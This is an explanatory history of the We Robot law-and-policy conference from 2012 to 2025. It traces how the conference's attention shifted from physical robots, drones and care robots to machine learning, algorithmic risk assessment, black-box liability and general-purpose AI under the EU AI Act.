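# How the We Robot Conference Moved from Physical Robots to Machine Learning and Generative AI

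## The first meetings, 2012 to 2016, and their focus on physical machines

We Robot is a yearly conference on the law and policy of robots. It first met in April 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law in Coral Gables, Florida. The next four meetings were at Stanford (2013), Miami (2014), the University of Washington in Seattle (2015) and Miami again (2016). Three law professors, Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr, founded the conference to bring lawyers together with engineers, according to net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) by the journalist Wendy Grossman, who has written up every meeting but one. The law school's *We Robot* page credits Froomkin alone. Grossman records no conference in 2024, because the organisers were moving it back to April after covid had forced it to September. The law school, however, lists a "We Robot Europe" that year.

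In the 2012 opening remarks, Froomkin argued for starting early because robots would transform society and cyberlaw, the law of the internet, had begun too late. Grossman reported in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun* that the hope was for lawyers to get the law of robots right from the beginning. To do that, they needed people who knew what the machines could do.

Calo's notice *We Robot* (2011), the first call for papers, set out a format that later calls kept. Authors submit full papers some weeks ahead, the organisers post them online, and participants read them before they arrive. A discussant opens each session by presenting and criticising the paper for no more than ten minutes. The author then has five minutes to reply, and open discussion fills the rest of the session. Only builders demonstrating a machine or a project present their own work. The discussant often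 comes from a different field than the author. In 2016, for example, Kerr, who taught law and philosophy, opened the session on a paper by the roboticist Bill Smart.

People at the early meetings mostly used "robot" to mean a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically on the world. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In *The Foreseeability of Human–AI Interactions*, Kowert (2017) compared it more to coaching than to programming. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, sound or code. Machine learning was on the conference programme by the second year, and generative AI came later.

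### Drones, cars, weapons and care robots

Most of the programme at the first We Robot, in 2012, concerned machines that could hurt people. F. Patrick Hubbard presented a paper on liability for physical injury from "sophisticated robots". Four more papers dealt with military robots, including one by Kerr and Katie Szilagyi on lethal autonomous machines and military necessity. Builders showed small flying vehicles and seagoing robots from Liquid Robotics. In a panel on social issues that covered people's attachment to machines, Kate Darling discussed legal rights for social robots and Sinziana Gutiu discussed sex robots and consent.

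The second meeting was titled "Getting Down to Business". In Boing Boing's *Call for papers* (2012), Calo listed its subjects as personal robots, drones, driverless cars, telepresence (using remote-controlled robots to be present somewhere else) and robotic surgery. The sessions listed in Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) match those subjects fairly well. Bryant Walker Smith spoke on human factors in robotic torts (civil wrongs for which the injured person can claim compensation). Diana Marina Cooper proposed a licensing approach to open robotics, in which people build robots from designs that others may copy and alter. One of the papers on war compared self-driving cars with autonomous weapons, because the designers of both must program decisions that may kill.

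The 2014 conference had a panel on drones. Peter Asaro considered whether the law should recognise a small protected airspace around each person, and Froomkin and Zak Colangelo wrote on self-defence against robots. Care robots became a prominent topic the next year. According to the abstracts in Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015), Drew Simshaw and colleagues warned that neglecting safety, security and privacy could harm patients and then lead to rules strict enough to stifle the field. Tamara Bonaci and colleagues examined "operator signatures", which can be used to identify the person controlling a robot remotely, to monitor that person in real time, and as evidence in court of who was in control.

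The programme of We Robot (2016) had sessions on autonomous vehicles, autonomous weapons, privacy around healthcare robots and low-cost underwater robots. Olivier Guilhem of Aldebaran Robotics brought Pepper, a humanoid robot that could walk around the conference holding its maker's hand. Grossman noted in net.wars' *Humans all the way down* (2016) that at least one participant found the sight "creepy".

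### Smart's line between a robot and a phone

At the first meeting, Smart and the law professor Neil Richards asked how the law should define a robot. People remembered Smart's joking answer when asked, in effect, how a robot differs from an artificial intelligence without a body. Grossman's report from that week quotes it as "My iPad can't stab me in my bed," though Grossman's column on the 2023 meeting has an iPhone instead. Either device may run clever software and hold a lot of information about its owner, but it has no arm. When similar software controls an arm, a wheel or a rotor, its mistakes can break bones, and the law of physical injury becomes relevant.

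Smart argued that robots, however sophisticated or autonomous, would remain tools, "a really, really fancy hammer". In 2014, Calo also drew on robots' physical nature when he named embodiment as one of three properties that set them apart.

The remark is flawed as a definition. An early Roomba vacuum cleaner could not stab anyone either, as Grossman later pointed out, and most people would call it a robot. The larger problem is that software, including software on a phone, can do serious harm without moving anything. Two of the 2012 papers already concerned such harm. Lisa Shay and colleagues wrote about automated law enforcement, and Kristen Thomasen wrote about automated interrogation, including a proposed immigration kiosk in which an avatar on one screen asks questions while a second screen flashes images to provoke measurable responses. The worry was due process, meaning a person's right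 to a fair procedure and to contest a decision.

### Software on the early programme

The organisers included software in the conference's scope from the start. Calo's 2011 call for papers listed "relevant differences between virtual and physical robots" among its topics, along with software that practises law or medicine without a licence.

The most far-reaching early paper on software was "The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Machine Learning" (2013), by Curtis Karnow, a judge. In the abstract of the published version, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) wrote that the usual theories of liability would probably fail to reach the companies and people that sell or use autonomous robots. Negligence makes a defendant liable for failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability can apply even to a defendant who took every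 care. Karnow treated foreseeability as central to tort liability, and it limits both theories. A court in Washington State applied that limit in 1954, when it refused to hold a company strictly liable after its blasting frightened mink on a nearby farm into killing their young, a far less foreseeable result than cracked walls.

Machine learning strains this rule because a machine's behaviour comes partly from data and experience rather than from its designers' instructions. A seller may therefore be able to say truthfully that nobody could have predicted the act that caused the injury, and the victim may then have no one to sue. Under Karnow's definition, drones, armed or unarmed, were not yet autonomous, even though the conference discussed them often. On this view, having a physical body does not by itself create the new legal problem. Karnow expected that robots' actions might one day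 fit traditional tort law, and that the legal tests would change in the process.

The question is still open. Abungu (2026) addresses it for AI agents that injure people and proposes that American courts change how they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Courts would use clear categories that favour the injured person instead of judging foreseeability case by case. They would keep the detailed inquiry for deciding later whether the defendant breached the duty and whether the breach was a close enough cause of the harm.

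Physical robots were meanwhile coming to depend on software running on distant computers, an approach called cloud robotics. According to Grossman's *Cautiously apocalyptic* (Open Rights Group, 2013), the only actual robot at the 2013 meeting was Ian Danforth's prototype pet, which chased a ball in a video. The pet was to send video, audio, movement data and its location to a central server. When one pet learned a trick, the server could pass it on to all the others. Danforth promised that no human would look at the data. This did not reassure Grossman, because a machine's decisions based on the data could cause harm even if no person saw it.

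A year later Kris Hauser, Andrew Proia and Drew Simshaw brought a paper on this arrangement, "Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles". Those principles are long-standing privacy guidelines that require organisations, among other things, to tell people what they collect and limit what they do with it. They are hard to apply to a robot that has to record a home to move through it, and whose recordings help to train other people's robots. Much of what a regulator would want to inspect is on a server rather than in the physical robot.

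The 2014 call for papers went furthest beyond physical machines, listing "software-only systems such as automated trading agents" second among its topics. In 2011 the virtual robot had appeared as something to compare with the physical one, but the 2014 call treated software without a body as a subject in its own right. Boing Boing (2013) reported that participants would also discuss whether to trust robot diagnosticians when nobody can understand the reasons for their choices. This problem, opacity, has little to do with whether the diagnostician has a physical body.

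Several authors answered the invitation. According to the We Robot 2014 programme, Avi and Sara Rushinek demonstrated trading software, and Kevin Bankston and Amie Stepanovich presented a paper on automated surveillance of private messages. Bankston and Stepanovich stretched the word "robot" to cover programs that scan email for spies, advertisers and spam filters. In their abstract, in We Robot's *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos*, they conclude that such scanning is as bad for privacy as a human reader, and possibly worse. On the first afternoon, Smart gave the audience a short quiz on what they thought a robot was.

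But the sessions could differ from what organisers hoped for in their calls for papers. The first topic in the 2015 call was the impact of artificial intelligence on civil liberties, including equal protection, privacy and the right to vote (Stanford CIS, 2014). Most of the meeting's time went to healthcare robots, telepresence, drones, consumer robots and brain implants. Software was a regular topic in these years, but a smaller one than the calls suggest.

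### Moral crumple zones

Military robots raised early doubts about the usual safeguard for automated systems, a human who can step in. Grossman (2012) wrote after that year's discussions that an operator with seconds to decide will probably accept whatever the machine suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, then asked what happens to that human after an accident.

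Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* opened the 2016 meeting, with Rebecca Crootof as discussant. (The journal version gives the year as 2015, but the programme has April 1, 2016, and the preprint (Elish 2016) went online two days later.) A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, in effect, those who designed and manage it.

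*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traced the process through the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people aboard. The plane was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces. Normally the computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which means losing lift because the wings meet the air too steeply. During the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly the plane without the stall protection.

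One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The design made matters worse. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. When the wings' angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

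French investigators found several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. Elish also describes two rules that shift blame toward pilots. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the pilot does little of the flying. For certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so the failure could only be the pilots'.

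Elish does not claim that the pilots flew well or that automation has made flying more dangerous. Flying's safety record has improved. The pattern also has exceptions. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had found the fault, and because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. A handful of well-known accidents can show how the mechanism works but not how common it is, and Elish writes about public blame rather than the outcome of lawsuits.

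A later accident did fit, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and intervene. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that automatic braking had been switched off. The driver had been looking down, so the blame had some basis, but it fell on the nearest human well before it fell on the software.

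Participants at the 2016 meeting also considered how people influence robots through design and data. Asaro asked in a paper whether a robot police officer would treat Black people more fairly than a human officer does, and concluded that it probably would not. Mary Anne Franks, the discussant, was sceptical of technical fixes. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables act as proxies for it. According to net.wars, one participant had hoped to "code blind" to defeat prejudice, but gave up the idea after reading Asaro's paper.

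## Machine learning and automated decisions join the agenda, 2017 to 2022

The sixth We Robot met at Yale Law School in the spring of 2017. The call for papers, *We Robot 2017 Now Accepting Paper Proposals* (2016), listed the effect of artificial intelligence on civil liberties first among its topics, as the call for the 2015 meeting had. The discussion matched the call more closely than it had in 2015. In Grossman's *Have robot, will legislate* (2017), regulating AI is one of the meeting's three themes, and the main conclusion was that it would take many different approaches.

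Marc Canellas and colleagues presented a paper on regulating systems in which people and automation share the work, such as partly self-driving cars. Canellas explained that most US states put liability on the driver. Drivers cannot check the car's software for faults, yet someone who sends the car out into a snowstorm may be partly to blame for a crash. *A framework for implementing meaningful human control of autonomous systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2017) addressed opacity, or the "black box problem". Drones also remained a topic. Kristen Thomasen criticised the repeated use of stories about sunbathing teenagers to argue for drone privacy rules, because the stories reduce privacy to physical safety and leave out who holds information about whom.

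### Doctors and machine diagnosis, 2018

Mark Lemley, a co-chair of the 2018 meeting at Stanford, repeatedly asked, "Why are robots different?" Grossman's answer, in *Deception* (2018), was physical risk. The first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had occurred only weeks earlier. But several papers in Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018) concerned software that has no physical contact with people.

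In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Equitable Growth, 2018), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau wrote about machine learning in medicine. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with a standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done. Once software diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it risks being sued, and a hospital has a reason to leave the diagnosis to the machine. Doctors then lose the skill from lack of practice. Medical knowledge may also stop advancing, because the software learns from past patients' records and fewer doctors are left to try anything new. The machine's decisions may not be easy for doctors to audit or understand. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed changing the standard of care to require doctors to keep a meaningful role.

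Calo and four colleagues asked whether tricking a robot counts as hacking. Legislators wrote computer crime laws with break-ins in mind, but someone who alters a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it has not broken into any computer. The programme also covered truck drivers, delivery robots, city streets and a proposal to tax robots. In Grossman's account, one long-time attendee said, in effect, that the early meetings had been more fun. The discussions had become darker each year as the problems became real, and Grossman's examples now included automated unfairness in criminal justice in Chicago and Durham.

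### Risk assessment and the "pile of math", 2019

A year later, when the conference returned to Miami, Grossman found participants less worried about being stabbed by a robot than about "the brains of the operation". One participant, Aaron Mannes, described AI as a "pile of math that can do some stuff", according to Grossman's *Math, monsters, and metaphors* (2019). Smart, who had called robots fancy hammers in 2012, now said AI was "just software".

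Such remarks were meant to direct attention to the people who choose the data and use the results. In Grossman's *The Algernon problem* (2019), an account of the workshop day, Kevin Bankston complained that science fiction had taught people to fear Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, instead of housing discrimination. Grossman also mentioned prisoners whose parole depends on software, an example of algorithmic decision-making, the use of software scores or classifications to make decisions about people.

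We Robot's *Program* (2018) for the April 2019 meeting lists "The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment", by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, YooJung Choi and the computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck. Risk assessment tools estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and courts use the estimate in deciding whom to release before trial. Most research had asked whether a given tool is fair. Solow-Niederman and colleagues argued that this question is too narrow, because a statute determines who may choose, adjust and check the tool.

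The paper's example was California's Money Bail Reform Act, which appeared in its earlier title, according to *We Robot 2019 Preliminary Program* (2019). The Act would have replaced cash bail with a system built on risk assessment, with authority split between the Judicial Council, a statewide body, and the county courts. A tool that has to be accurate and unbiased across California may fit a particular county badly, but tailoring it to that county may make it fail a statewide test. The paper traced three technical consequences.

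One paper concerns proxies for race, such as postcodes. A postcode tracks race more closely in some counties than in others, so a variable that is harmless in one place may be harmful in another.

Another is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. Suppose that a tool labels people "high risk" in two counties, with these invented figures:

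| | County A | County B | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Second group | 16 of 200 (8%) | 304 of 800 (38%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

In each county, the tool labels the first group high risk slightly more often than the second. Across both counties combined, it labels the second group high risk twice as often, because most of that group live in the county with the higher rates. A state auditor and a county auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group the tool disfavours without either making an arithmetic mistake.

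The third consequence comes from having to choose where on the software's scale "medium risk" becomes "high risk". Whoever sets this threshold is deciding how many people to detain to prevent one missed hearing or new offence. If each county sets its own threshold, two people with the same score can be treated differently in neighbouring counties. With a single statewide threshold, a county cannot adjust for local conditions, such as how easily people can get to court.

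A simple checklist that anyone can read would raise the same three problems, so they don't depend on the tool being opaque. The paper could draw only on the Act's text because a referendum had already put the Act on hold. California's voters rejected it in November 2020.

The 2019 conference still included papers on physical machines. Mason Marks presented one on delivery robots. Dunn, another attendee who wrote up the meeting, reported that Thomasen, the discussant, connected companies' use of public space for these robots with settler and colonial attitudes to land. Karen Levy, Solon Barocas and Alexandra Mateescu examined precision agriculture, which uses large machines, but the dispute was about the privacy of the farm's data.

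### The Ottawa call and biased data, 2020

The University of Ottawa was to host the 2020 meeting, the first outside the United States. In the call for proposals, We Robot asked how law and policy should react to robots, a term it "defined broadly to include artificial intelligence". Proposals were due on October 7, 2019, and full papers the following February. Software had been on the list of topics since the first call, but this call put it under the definition of a robot. The list still included autonomous weapons, underwater robots and people working beside machines on assembly lines.

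Covid then moved the 2020 conference online, without physical robots. The organisers had planned to meet on April 2-4, but according to the University of Ottawa's *WeRobot Heads North!*, they met on September 22-25 instead. A Swiss prototype robot could not be brought. Grossman's *The zero on the phone* (2020) describes the robots under discussion as "remarkably (appropriately) abstract". Grossman also thought the mood had changed, because people had been eager to embrace robots at the start and others were now imposing disembodied AI on them.

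The papers in the University of Ottawa's *Papers discussed as part of the virtual edition of We Robot 2020* covered facial recognition, identity manipulation, Canada's directive on automated decision-making by government, and the harm that platforms' algorithms do to marginalised communities. Cynthia Khoo's paper on platforms found that companies had often known about the potential harm and ignored it. This weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. Karnow had raised that difficulty of prediction in 2013.

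A model trained on past decisions also learns the prejudice in them. Alice Xiang compared engineers' methods for correcting this with American anti-discrimination law. One common method sets a different cut-off score for each group so that the model makes errors at similar rates for all of them. This requires using each person's race or sex, which anti-discrimination law prohibits as a basis for decisions. Xiang warned that most approaches in the machine learning literature "might actually be illegal if they are ever tested in court".

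Emily McBain-Ashfield and Jason Millar looked at an earlier step, the labelling of data. Sentiment analysis software classifies text by the feelings it expresses, and it needs labelled examples. Researchers can label them by hand, have a program do it from a dictionary of seed words, or pay online workers to do it. Hand labelling is slow, labelling from a dictionary produces crude mistakes, and online workers may come from a different language or culture than the people who wrote the text. Any stereotypes that enter at this stage then look like objective data to whoever uses the model.

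Osonde Osoba, the discussant, said that selling such models amounted to "unregulated experimentation on humans". The 2020 column shows that Osoba was talking about models of emotion, but Grossman later applied the phrase to exploitation by AI and bias in historical data generally, in a one-line summary of the year in the net.wars history of the conference.

### Where a black box begins, 2021

"The Legal Construction of Black Boxes" opened the 2021 conference, which the University of Miami hosted online. The computer scientists Elizabeth Kumar and Suresh Venkatasubramanian wrote it with the law professor Andrew Selbst, and Calo was the discussant.

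The paper starts from abstraction, described in its abstract (We Robot, 2021) as a fundamental technique in computer science. An engineer describes a system entirely by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. Anyone who knows these can use the system as a black box, without knowing what happens inside. Someone has to choose the inputs and outputs, and that choice sets the boundary of the box. Kumar and colleagues argued that the choice is also a claim that the developer is responsible for what happens inside the boundary and the user for what happens outside it. If a court accepts the developer's boundary as a fact, it lets the developer decide part of the case.

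Grossman's *Plausible diversions* (2021) illustrates the idea with a coffee maker. The manufacturer is at fault if clean water and real coffee come out as toxic sludge, but not if someone fills the machine with poisoned water and ground acorns. The boundary here runs around the machine, and the water is outside it. A customer in a café, however, expects the café to produce drinkable coffee. The café's owner chose the water supply, so even though the machine is the same, the water is now inside the boundary and the owner is responsible if it is poisoned.

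The same reasoning applies to a hiring model. Suppose a vendor sells software that predicts from a CV how long an applicant would stay in a job, and an employer rejects everyone with a predicted stay of less than three years. The rejected applicants are mostly women, because women in the past more often left to look after children. If the system is only the software, its input is a CV, its output is a number of years, and the test is whether the prediction is accurate. The prediction may well be accurate, in which case the vendor has delivered what it promised and the employer can say it relied on a sound tool.

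If the boundary is drawn around the whole hiring process, the input is a pool of applicants and the output is a list of people to interview. Inside are the decisions to predict length of stay rather than quality of work, to learn from past employees' careers, and to set the cut-off at three years. A court doesn't need to know anything about the model's internal calculations to ask who made each decision, what alternatives there were and whether other employers do the same.

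The difficulty that opacity creates therefore depends partly on what the law chooses to require. A plaintiff may never find out why the model scored one applicant at 2.8 years, but may not need to. Kumar and colleagues applied the argument to foreseeability in tort as well as to discrimination. A developer who cannot foresee a particular error may still be able to foresee that a model will make errors in untested conditions.

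The approach does not settle which boundary is right, so each side will propose the one that suits it, and judges will need expert witnesses to tell them what competent developers normally do. In another paper that year, Canellas proposed a blunter solution, which was to redefine intentional discrimination and apply strict liability, because complex systems of people and machines leave gaps in which no plaintiff can prove liability. Khoo, now the discussant, agreed that one can look at outcomes without understanding the technology.

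The full programme in We Robot (2021) also had panels on field robotics and health robotics, with papers on ocean robots, pavement robots and the risks of personalising robots for people with dementia. In the University of Miami's *From Robot Companions to Robot Rights to Smart Farming* (2021), Froomkin spoke about physical machines: "Robots are moving out of the warehouse and into our lives." The same article described the conference's subject as robots "and the AIs that often control them".

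### Generative AI before ChatGPT

We Robot participants discussed machine-made works and large language models (the kind of generative AI that produces text) at two meetings before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The 2019 programme closed with a panel called "AI & Authorship", which Kate Darling moderated. It had one paper on patents and two on copyright. Sarit Mizrahi asked whether the law should protect "robotic faux-riginality", and Carys Craig and Ian Kerr contributed "The Death of the AI Author".

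Copyright usually requires an author, and some scholars had begun to argue that as programs became more sophisticated and independent, the law could easily treat them as authors. Craig and Kerr replied that a program's sophistication is irrelevant, because AI authorship is a category mistake about what an author is. They built on an older criticism of the "romantic author", the lone genius who creates from nothing. Real authors, they argued, borrow from, answer and address other people, so authorship is a form of communication between people in a society. A program takes no part in that communication, even if it produces a fine poem. They concluded that anyone who rejects the romantic author must also reject the AI author, since the case for AI authorship rests on the same idea of a solitary originator.

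If they are right, no improvement in the models can turn a program into an author, so the argument is as strong against today's models as against those of 2019. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks copyright exists mainly to pay for the production of useful works. That person would want to know whether people would invest too little in machine-made works without protection, which can't be determined from a theory of authorship.

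Language models first appeared by name on the programme in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, held a session on the "Societal Implications of Large Language Models" as a demonstration rather than a paper. Participants could watch a recording beforehand, and Brundage answered questions live during a break on each of the two main days.

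Noam Kolt's "Predicting Consumer Contracts" had a full hour, with the AI researcher Meg Mitchell as discussant. Kolt tested whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, could answer questions about websites' terms of service, the kind of contract that consumers accept without reading. GPT-3 could pick up subtle cues in the contracts, but it did poorly on some questions about terms that favour the consumer. Its answers also depended heavily on how Kolt worded the question, while changes to the wording of the contract made surprisingly little difference. This would be a problem in a legal adviser, because two people with the same contract could get different answers by wording their questions differently. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.

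Language models were still a minor subject. In the column on the 2021 conference, Grossman mentions neither Brundage nor Kolt and writes much more about self-driving cars and farming.

### Sociotechnical systems, September 2022

After the 2022 meeting in Seattle, Grossman wrote that "robots have stopped being robots." The phrase "sociotechnical systems" kept recurring there, meaning technology considered together with the people and institutions that use it. In *Insert a human* (2022), Grossman welcomes this as the end of a long move away from thinking of robots as machines that operate on their own.

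The first paper was about humans in the loop, the people who review an automated decision or can override it. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticised lawmakers who respond to a flawed system by adding a person to it. They called this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "machines are better at" and "men are better at". People are flexible and machines do not get bored, but a system that uses both does not automatically combine their strengths. Adding a person makes the system more complicated, and that person may have no clear job except to take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Selbst said in the discussion that the loop matters more than the human. For example, a judge has wide discretion whatever the risk score, and a benefits clerk may quietly adjust what goes into the software to help a vulnerable child.

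This is a serious problem for the 2018 proposal to keep doctors involved in diagnosis. Requiring a doctor to take part does little unless the rule also defines the doctor's role and ensures they have the time and skill for it.

Physical robots were still part of We Robot in 2022. In its call for that year, the conference gave priority to hardware demonstrations and asked people to bring their own robots, and attendees met Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Other papers dealt with police use of robot dogs and with what happens to people when a robot they rely on reaches the end of its life. Daniella DiPaola described research with 75 children on advertising by personal robots. The children could choose no advertisements, advertisements that the robot openly identified, or advertisements slipped into casual conversation. They chose the last option because they felt it showed that the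 robot knew them, even though they knew that its makers had designed it to be a "friend". Their choice conflicts with the assumption behind disclosure rules that people would rather know when someone is selling to them.

A paper on algorithmic disgorgement concerned a remedy that applies to machine learning models rather than physical robots. GeekWire's preview of the conference described it as a new tool for regulators, who order a company to remove or destroy models built on data it obtained unfairly or deceptively. Deleting only the data would let the company keep benefiting from it through the trained model. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The remedy is easiest to justify when most of the data was obtained improperly. If only a small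 part of a very large training set was, destroying the whole model is a much harsher penalty, and removing only that part's influence is technically difficult.

Calo told GeekWire that many of the questions the conference had predicted had since come up. The article's examples were liability when a person and a self-driving car share control, as in the fatal Uber crash, and copyright in art made with tools such as DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The 2019 panel supports Calo's copyright example only on authorship. Its paper titles refer to what machines produce and to patents, but none mentions copying artists' work to train the models.

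## General-purpose models and software agents, 2023 to 2026

We Robot met at Boston University on September 29 and 30, 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grossman wrote in net.wars that for much of the meeting, abstract AI (algorithms on computers that cannot move) seemed to have "swallowed the robots" the founders had wanted to discuss.

Participants still saw physical robots. Before the conference, they could visit Boston Dynamics and watch the humanoid robot Atlas do gymnastics. Grossman found this cute but doubted that it was useful, and thought a washing machine was smarter. In one session, participants played a game about designing drone deliveries for a city. Grossman's table chose a municipal service, partly because competing companies would make more noise. During the game, Lael Odhner defined a robot as "a literary device we use to voice our discomfort with technology".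 That definition covers software as easily as machines, unlike Smart's remark about being stabbed in bed.

We Robot 2023 included papers on specific kinds of robots and papers that did not focus on any particular machine. Max Isaacs and colleagues wrote about regulating police robots, and Igor Vuletic and Ivan Koprivcic wrote about who is liable when an autonomous robot surgeon makes a mistake. In a paper on safety techniques for mobile robots, Kegan Strawn and Daniel Sokol suggested borrowing the idea of consent from medical ethics. Someone then described a street where every pedestrian had to consent to every passing experimental Tesla. In one of the papers not focused on a particular machine, Calo and Daniella DiPaola argued that vulnerability is a state anyone can be in, rather than a trait of certain groups, and that companies can create and exploit it.

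No paper title at We Robot 2023 mentioned ChatGPT or language models. The conference's call for papers required authors to register abstracts by March 28, 2023, which gave them four months to react to ChatGPT's release. One title mentioned general-purpose AI, the EU AI Act's category for models that can perform many different tasks.

### General-purpose AI and the EU AI Act

Claire Boine, a doctoral researcher in law, and the computer scientist David Rolnick wrote *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023) while the Act was still under negotiation. Legislators had added provisions on general-purpose AI late in the process. Boine and Rolnick argued that these provisions fitted badly because the drafters had built the rest of the law around what a system is for.

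The European Commission took this approach from product safety law. Permeable fabric laid under a road has to meet one European standard, and the same fabric in a dam has to meet another. Consumer law is similar. Boine and Rolnick mention a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall. Most buyers would not have cared, but the seller had sold it for competitions with a height limit.

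The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intended, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose helped determine whether the system was high-risk, and so whether it had to meet the Act's safety requirements. It also limited how much testing providers had to do, and affected how accurate the system had to be and how long they had to keep logs. This approach works for software that sorts CVs, because recruitment is on the high-risk list and the provider can check whether the software treats some groups of applicants worse than others.

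A language model has no single purpose of this kind. A company might release one for working with text in general, and an employer might then use it to sort CVs, a landlord to screen tenants and a student to practise French. The provider intended none of these uses in particular, so the draft did not specify which tests it had to run or how accurate the model had to be. This gap existed well before ChatGPT drew attention to it, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the draft appeared.

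Boine and Rolnick explain the omission by the history of the term "artificial intelligence". People used to picture AI as an agent that makes plans and carries them out, and the Commission's 2018 definition described systems that act "with some degree of autonomy". Then came scandals over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target political messages. Both relied on fairly ordinary statistics, and COMPAS needed only five or six variables for each score. Journalists and policymakers still called such tools AI, and by 2021 the Commission was defining AI as a kind of software. Boine and Rolnick read the draft as assuming that harm depends on where people use a system, falls on individuals, and comes from flawed data.

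The evidence for this account is circumstantial but reasonable. Bias in predicting reoffending is one of the few concrete examples of harm in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out the approach of the later draft. We Robot's agenda had also moved over those years from autonomous machines to risk scores.

ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The final Act kept the purpose-based rules and added separate ones for general-purpose models. The Act treats these models differently from the systems that other companies build on them, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *General Purpose AI and the EU AI Act*. Its definition, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently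 perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Dipshan in *'General Purpose' AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*.

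None of this requires a regulator to know what a model is for, so the final Act meets part of Boine and Rolnick's criticism. The purpose-based rules still apply when a company adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. The company then takes on a provider's duties for the system, even though it may know little about how the underlying model works. Kumar and colleagues had examined this kind of boundary in 2021, between the model and the hiring process. The title of Boine and Rolnick's later article, *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025), suggests that the additions did not satisfy them.

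### Windsor, 2025

The next conference took place on April 3-5, 2025, at the University of Windsor in Ontario, with Kristen Thomasen as chair. The *We Robot 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) described robots spreading "from the battlefield to the home" and did not mention artificial intelligence, but most of the papers written in response were about AI.

Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025) lists fourteen papers in the main sessions, and three have robots in their titles. Vasanthi Venkatesh wrote on robotic agriculture, Beatrice Panattoni on crime that robots facilitate, and Adeline Schneider and colleagues on how robots' expressions affect public perception. The university's engineering students also brought a Mars rover. The rest of the program included panels on AI governance and on AI and discrimination, and a paper on facial recognition in American football. Christina Lee looked for remedies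 "beyond algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models and which participants had discussed in 2022.

Clare Huntington's "AI Companions and Family Law" and Marina Pavlovic and Katie Szilagyi's "Consensus ad artificialis" shared the prize named after Ian Kerr. We Robot had covered people's attachment to machines since Darling's 2012 paper on social robots, but a companion can now be an app. Pavlovic and Szilagyi's title plays on *consensus ad idem*, the meeting of minds that contract law traditionally requires.

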